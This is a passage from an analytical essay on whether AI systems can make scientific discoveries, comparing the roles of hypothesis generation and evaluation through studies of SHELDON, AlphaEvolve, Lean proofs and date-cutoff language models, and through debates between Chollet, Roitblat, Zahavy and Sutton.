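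Joshi and colleagues counted the causes that SHELDON proposed separately from those that it tested. Across 30 computer failures with 77 true causes, they compared it with GoS, a system that concentrates on its most probable hypothesis:

| System | True causes proposed | Proposed causes tested |
|---|---|---|
| SHELDON | 59 of 77 | 58 of 59 |
| GoS | 36 of 77 | 23 of 36 |

SHELDON therefore tested 58 true causes and GoS tested 23. If GoS had tested its proposals as thoroughly as SHELDON did, it would have tested about 35. If it had proposed as many true causes as SHELDON but still tested its own share of them, it would have tested about 38. Better proposals and more thorough testing contributed about equally to SHELDON's lead.

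Removing the search for observations lowered SHELDON's score on these failures from 66.7% to 53.3%, or four fewer of the 30. Stopping the search for new hypotheses after the first round had the same effect. On a set of medical cases, however, removing the search for observations lowered the score by 14 percentage points, while stopping the search for new hypotheses lowered it by only two. The first round's hypotheses may already have included the right diagnosis in most of those cases, so the system mainly needed evidence to choose among the hypotheses it had.

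These tests used records and computer systems that SHELDON could inspect quickly. They don't show how well the method would work if every observation required a new laboratory experiment.

### Whether proposals or tests limit the results

The generator is the main limit when a test is easy to run and almost never accepts a wrong answer. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of any of Bloom's conjectures, but most of the models' attempts ran out of money before producing one, and a better test would not have helped them.

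However, even an accurate test can reject a good idea that isn't in the right form. The AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that Lean's library did not yet contain. In some of the failures in Epoch's runs, the model may therefore have had a correct argument that it could not write in Lean within its budget.

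The evaluator is the main limit when a high score doesn't guarantee a good solution. In Pelleriti and colleagues' study, four programming systems used public tests to improve their programs, which the researchers then scored on private tests. Two of the systems had *overfitted* on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their programs had improved on the public tests without improving in general. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its result on the private tests fell by 1,610 rating points. A stronger generator could make this worse by finding more ways to raise the public score.

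Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in data centres. They scored candidates in a simulator, then guarded against overfitting by checking the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and measuring its effect after introducing it. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been wasted.

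Expert judgement is often the only test, and it can't keep up with a fast generator. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 to 2,166 reviews. Lean proofs can remove much of the work of checking correctness, but experts still have to decide which results are new and worth knowing.

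## Whether the emphasis on learning misleads

Several influential accounts of general intelligence put learning at the centre. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills. He argued that skill alone shows little, because designers can build it in or buy it with enormous amounts of practice. His formula gives a system credit for each task it masters. Leaving out the weights he puts on different tasks and courses of training, the credit is

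$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the training examples show. Priors are the share the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each needs 0.2 of experience, but one starts with priors of 0.1 and the other with 0.8. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a credit of 2 and the second 0.6. The first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, although both now do the task equally well.

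*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places the same emphasis on learning. It recommends judging how general a system is by how much it learns instead of how much it knows. In its example, Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town, while Beth studies a map. To get from any of 50 places to any other, Alice would need to memorise 2,450 routes, while Beth needs only the map. The page acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

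Beth's advantage is partly that she has a better generator. Once she knows the map, she still has to come up with a route that nobody taught her. A critic could say that calling this "learning" hides the step that matters. A defender could answer that the map was worth learning because it makes new routes easy to produce.

### The case against learning

The critic's argument has five steps:

1. Learning selects among candidates in a space that someone else has provided.
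2. A generally intelligent system has to deal with problems for which nobody has given it the right representation.
3. Selection can't produce a representation that the space lacks.
4. So general intelligence requires something besides learning.
5. People who define or measure intelligence as learning are therefore likely to overlook it.

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a version of this argument in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that every machine learning system has a representation, a measure of success and a method of updating, and that learning is "finding a path" through a space of parameter values. People provide the space, the measure and the method. Roitblat thinks larger networks and other popular ideas produce better problem solvers but don't address where the space comes from. He says a truly general system would have to define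 and structure its own problems.

Roitblat was writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and people now do less of the work of representing each problem. For example, Epoch AI used AI to translate some of its Erdős conjectures into Lean. This is a modest case, since the conjectures already existed in ordinary mathematical language, but it shows that a learned system can produce a representation for a particular problem.

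He claims more generally that a network's structure determines every representation it could learn. Like Heninger's claim about recombination, this applies equally to brains, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines.

### What the premises need

The first premise is true by definition if "learning" means choosing within a fixed space. But neither Chollet nor the book's supplement uses the word so narrowly, so the premise must also hold for broader meanings.

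If learning means any lasting change that experience makes, it is hard to accept both the first and third premises, because they need different meanings of "the space". The third premise needs it to mean the candidates that a system would produce in a reasonable time. The right representation may well be missing from that space, but learning can add it, just as AlphaZero's training turned moves that its policy had ranked low into early proposals. The first premise needs "the space" to mean everything the system could ever express. Learning can't enlarge that space, but if the system's language is universal, the space already includes everything a computer could describe.

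The same difficulty arises when learning means becoming better at new tasks. DreamCoder's library made some programs far easier to find without adding to what its starting language could express. The argument holds for a system whose language is fixed and narrow, such as a program that can describe only number rules with a constant step.

A defender of learning can cite AlphaZero's policy as a counterexample, because it is a learned generator. The critic can correctly reply that people supplied the rules of the game, the reward and the network. But by that standard, no person's generator would count as their own either, because evolution supplied their brain and other people supplied most of their concepts.

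A more useful question is how much of the answer the set-up already contained. Schmidhuber's search program learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, but he had raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to help. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with no examples of good chess. Chollet's formula accounts for this difference, at least in principle, because it counts anything the designers built in as priors and gives the system less credit. His definition therefore addresses much of Roitblat's complaint, although measuring a real system's priors is very difficult.

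Whether the second premise is true depends on how new a representation has to be. Planning an unfamiliar shopping trip means deciding which constraints matter, and most adults can do that. Hardly anyone has invented a principle of physics, so if general intelligence requires the ability to do so, most people don't have general intelligence.

Physicists report a gap of this kind in current models. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 study in which physicists checked 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests and found that only 12 contained real errors in the physics. John Sous of Yale, commenting on the study, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he is much less sure that it can take something confusing and build a model to explain it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow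 In Einstein's Footsteps?*, likewise say that AI lacks the ability to pose the right questions or invent the principles that guide a new theory. These are expert judgements about present systems, and they don't show that learning couldn't produce the missing ability.

The fifth step is about researchers' habits, so an argument about algorithms can't settle it. One piece of evidence against it is ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to go with his definition. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, without being given a list of rules to choose from. So a definition based on learning led to a test in which proposing candidate rules is a large part of the task.

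### Whether stored knowledge does the work

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, accepts the narrow definition of learning but concludes that intelligence depends mostly on the abstractions a system has already stored, and much less on its ability to make new ones. For example, a child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the one-digit table and uses it in a method for longer numbers. She becomes far quicker because she can reuse earlier work.

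The post criticizes an old claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. It argues that three frames probably don't contain enough information. Even if they did, working out the theory would take many steps, and a system could skip steps only by using knowledge it already had. General relativity could therefore be in the system's hypothesis space without being in its reachable set.

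Another of the post's examples creates a problem for anyone who measures intelligence by learning. Suppose an engineer gives a network random weights that, by near-impossible luck, are identical to those of a fully trained language model. The network has learned nothing, yet it can do everything the trained model can. Chollet's formula would give it little credit, because all its abilities would count as priors. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how a system acquired its abilities, but someone who wants to predict what the network will be able to do should treat it exactly like the trained one.

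Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a related view of language models in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They say the models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, in a direction determined by the prompt. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people were much more likely to discover a rule when they had already learned a useful part of it.

Stored knowledge can explain why experts have good ideas quickly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because somebody had to produce each abstraction before anyone could store it. The post itself says that all this knowledge "has to come from somewhere", and for human science that means earlier proposals and tests.

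### General relativity as a test case

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack one particular way of producing candidates. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Peirce's three kinds of inference. An iron gate can illustrate them:

- *Deduction* starts from the rule that iron rusts in the rain and the fact that this gate stood in the rain, and concludes that the gate is rusty.
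- *Induction* starts from many gates, some wet and some dry, and infers the rule.
- *Abduction* starts from the rule and a rusty gate, and infers that the gate stood in the rain.

Zahavy says language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but he denies that they can make the "jump" from experience to new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that they can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known ones, as a doctor does when diagnosing a familiar disease. His claim is about explanations that nobody has yet put into words.

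His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When Einstein began work on the theory in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost all the evidence.
2. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct.
3. Deduction couldn't supply the new principles either, because deduction needs principles to start from.
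4. Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling freely from a roof and feeling no gravity.
5. A language model has only text and no such experience, so it can't do the same.

Newton's theory did fit the evidence very well. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels around the Sun in that time. Astronomers had explained the drift by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a system that sought the shortest description of the data would also have preferred an extra planet to a new geometry.

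However, an error signal can also come from a conflict between theories, without a new observation. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with the special theory of relativity Einstein published in 1905. Zahavy acknowledges that this kind of conflict motivated Einstein, and that a modern AI could plausibly find it by searching the literature for inconsistencies. He replies that finding a conflict doesn't resolve it. He is right, but this changes the argument, because it means Einstein had a clear problem and needed a good proposal for solving it.

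The principle that solved the problem could also be stated in words that were ordinary in 1907. Einstein's "happiest thought" was that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Since a language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, the claim that it is "structurally incapable" of producing that sentence is too strong. The weaker claim, that a model trained on the physics of 1906 would almost never write it and build a theory on it, may well be true.

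Zahavy's own account of the history also shows how much evaluation mattered. Einstein made the jump in 1907, and in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrote down a quantity very close to the one in the final equations. They rejected it because they wrongly believed that it disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein then spent two years on a wrong theory before he returned to the earlier approach. A better test in 1913 might have prevented much of this delay.

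### Whether simulation would supply the jump

Zahavy's remedy is a *world model*, a system that simulates an environment and predicts what will happen in it. He doesn't think a video generator such as Google's Veo is enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos. He prefers systems such as Genie, in which an AI agent can act on the simulated world. An agent that could cut the cable of a simulated lift might run its own version of Einstein's thought experiments.

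In one of Einstein's thought experiments, a physicist stands in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When he lets go of several objects, the floor moves up to meet them, and to him they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing.

A simulator would not have given Einstein that conclusion. Newton's laws predict everything that happens in the lift, and physicists could have imagined the scene at any time in the previous two centuries. Einstein's contribution was to treat the two situations as one and build a theory on that. Zahavy identifies the step from simulation to formal axioms as the main bottleneck, but he says much more about how to build the simulator than about how a system would take that step.

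A world model may also predict well without containing the right laws. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how researchers trained a model to predict orbits, then asked whether it had learned Newton's laws. Zahavy cites this study as evidence that models can fit the data with a flawed picture of the world. The finding also counts against his remedy, because a simulator trained on prediction could have the same flaw.

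The claim that Einstein needed bodily experience rests mainly on his own descriptions of how he thought, but people don't always solve problems the way they think they do, as Roitblat told VentureBeat. *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To*, an unsigned reply to Zahavy, points to Einstein's job at the Swiss patent office as another possible source of ideas. He worked there from 1902 to 1909, when inventors were submitting designs for synchronising distant clocks, and a question about distant clocks is central to his 1905 paper. Historians disagree about how much this influenced him, but a model could get the same material from text.

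### Sutton's different diagnosis

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from 2026, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton instead locates the problem in evaluation. Like Campbell, he says that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. Generative models already have variation, because they generate words partly at random. After ordinary *supervised learning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples, they cannot evaluate what they produce and so cannot keep the best of it.

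Sutton goes further and says that such a model's output is never both novel and good, because it is good only when it follows the data and novel only when it follows chance. This is too strong, because chance can choose among options that the data have made likely to be good. Suppose a model writes plans of ten steps, and at each step it has a 90% chance of choosing one of four sensible options. About 35% of its plans will be sensible throughout. More than a million such plans are possible, so if the training data contained only a thousand of them, nearly all the model's good plans would be new. Sutton is still right that the model would not be able to identify which of its plans were good.

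Sutton's claim covers only systems that learn purely from examples. He names AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good, and says some language models now have added features that make them more than imitators. Reinforcement learning with checked answers adds evaluation during training, and AlphaEvolve adds it while the system runs. The talk is therefore a poor argument against today's strongest systems as a group.

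AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits awkwardly on Sutton's list because it learned mostly from examples of known structures. If it made discoveries, either supervised learning can lead to discoveries or the evaluation came from the scientists who used its predictions. Sutton allows for the second possibility when he says that a person who picks the best of a model's pictures completes the process of discovery.

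### Where Sutton and Zahavy disagree

Both think that imitating text is not enough for science, but they disagree about what to add:

| | Zahavy | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| What generative models lack | A way to propose new axioms | Evaluation and retention |
| What would help | Simulated physical experience | An explicit goal that the system can use |
| World models | A promising route to new axioms | Not enough on their own |
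| AlphaProof | Deduction from given premises | True creativity and discovery |

AlphaEvolve shows the difference between the two views well, because it has all three things Sutton asks for. Zahavy says it still can't make the jump, because it improves solutions within a fixed framework that people set.

Suppose researchers had a perfect and instant test for theories of gravity, and connected it to a language model trained only on physics up to 1906. Sutton's account implies that this system would have everything discovery requires, while Zahavy's implies that it would keep testing variations of Newton's theory and never propose the right principles. They disagree about the size of $q$, the probability that the model proposes those principles in one attempt. If $q$ were one in a million, the system would have a 63% chance of finding them in a million attempts. If it were one in $10^{30}$,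 the test would be useless in practice. Sutton accepts that good variation is partly informed, but he doesn't say how a system would get the information to make $q$ large enough.

A perfect test for theories of gravity is also hard to imagine. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that an AI could write down a new theory and check that it agrees with known data, but only observation could show whether it describes the real world. General relativity predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as in a Newtonian estimate. Astronomers first measured this in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity but no experiment that distinguishes between them.

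One recent case shows what can happen without such an experiment. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), one physicist pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and another critic called the paper a publicity stunt. Sutton's advice to share goals with AI systems works well where a computer can check progress towards the goal, but it helps much less where experts can't yet agree on whether a candidate is good.

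### Models that stop at a date

Nobody can test Zahavy's claim on an ordinary language model, because its training data are full of general relativity. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with the theory. He said he would count success as artificial general intelligence.

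A training cutoff of 1911 is too late for Zahavy's purposes. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and included it in a review article he wrote that year, so the training data could already contain it. Much of the remaining work was the search for equations, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do if it had Einstein's assumptions. A test of whether a model could make the jump to the 1907 idea would need training data that stops at about the end of 1906.

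A modern model told to pretend that it is 1906 may still use later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to train new models on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Relativity and quantum mechanics both predate 1931, so Talkie could be tested only on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission.

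GPT-1900 is a smaller model with an earlier cutoff date. Its developer first trained it on about 22 billion tokens of old text and then on physics books. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

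That score is weak evidence of discovery. The developer chose this version because it scored highest on the evaluation, which tends to inflate the result. Some of the relevant physics may also have been in the training data. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model "includes some post-1900 data", and the developer made a separate version to avoid this. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the starting point for the physics reasoning models, mentions physics texts from before 1905. Such texts could include Max Planck's 1900 explanation of the radiation from hot objects, which supposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. This radiation is one of the subjects GPT-1900 has to explain.

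The set-up also helps the model a great deal, because a person who knew how physics developed chose the observations and told the model that they contradicted the old theories. Zahavy's argument is about a case where no striking observation pointed to the answer. Success with the photoelectric effect would show that a model can respond to an anomaly, which is a different ability from seeing that a successful theory needs replacing.

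Keeping later knowledge out is difficult even for careful researchers. If one token in 10,000 of GPT-1900's original training data came from a later period, that would still be 2.2 million tokens, or more than a dozen long books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measure is surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to an event's description. Surprise should rise for events after the model's date, and it does, although for some models the rise begins slightly earlier.

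*Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, found a gradual rise that also began before the model's official date of 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of its later material stop at 1820, because officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. A model can therefore have too little material from the years just before its date. This would be a serious fault in a test of general relativity, because Einstein published the special theory in the years just before such a model's date.

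For now, failure in such a test would be weak evidence about the limits of language models in general. GPT-1900 has only 3.29 billion parameters, and even Talkie was trained on far less text than a leading modern model. A model that can't do ordinary physics problems well won't discover relativity. Thomas Wolf has suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that shouldn't be in its training data, which would allow researchers to use full-sized models. They would have to wait for a suitable discovery and make sure that nobody had published the main idea before the training data ended.

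A success would be more informative, but it would count against only one of the two diagnoses. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1906 wrote a million proposals about gravity, and examiners found Einstein's principle among them. If no later text had leaked into the training data, this would refute the claim that a language model can't produce the principle. But the examiners would have recognised it because they already knew the theory, so they would have supplied the evaluation that Sutton says is missing. A physicist in 1906 would have had to pick it out of the million proposals without that knowledge.
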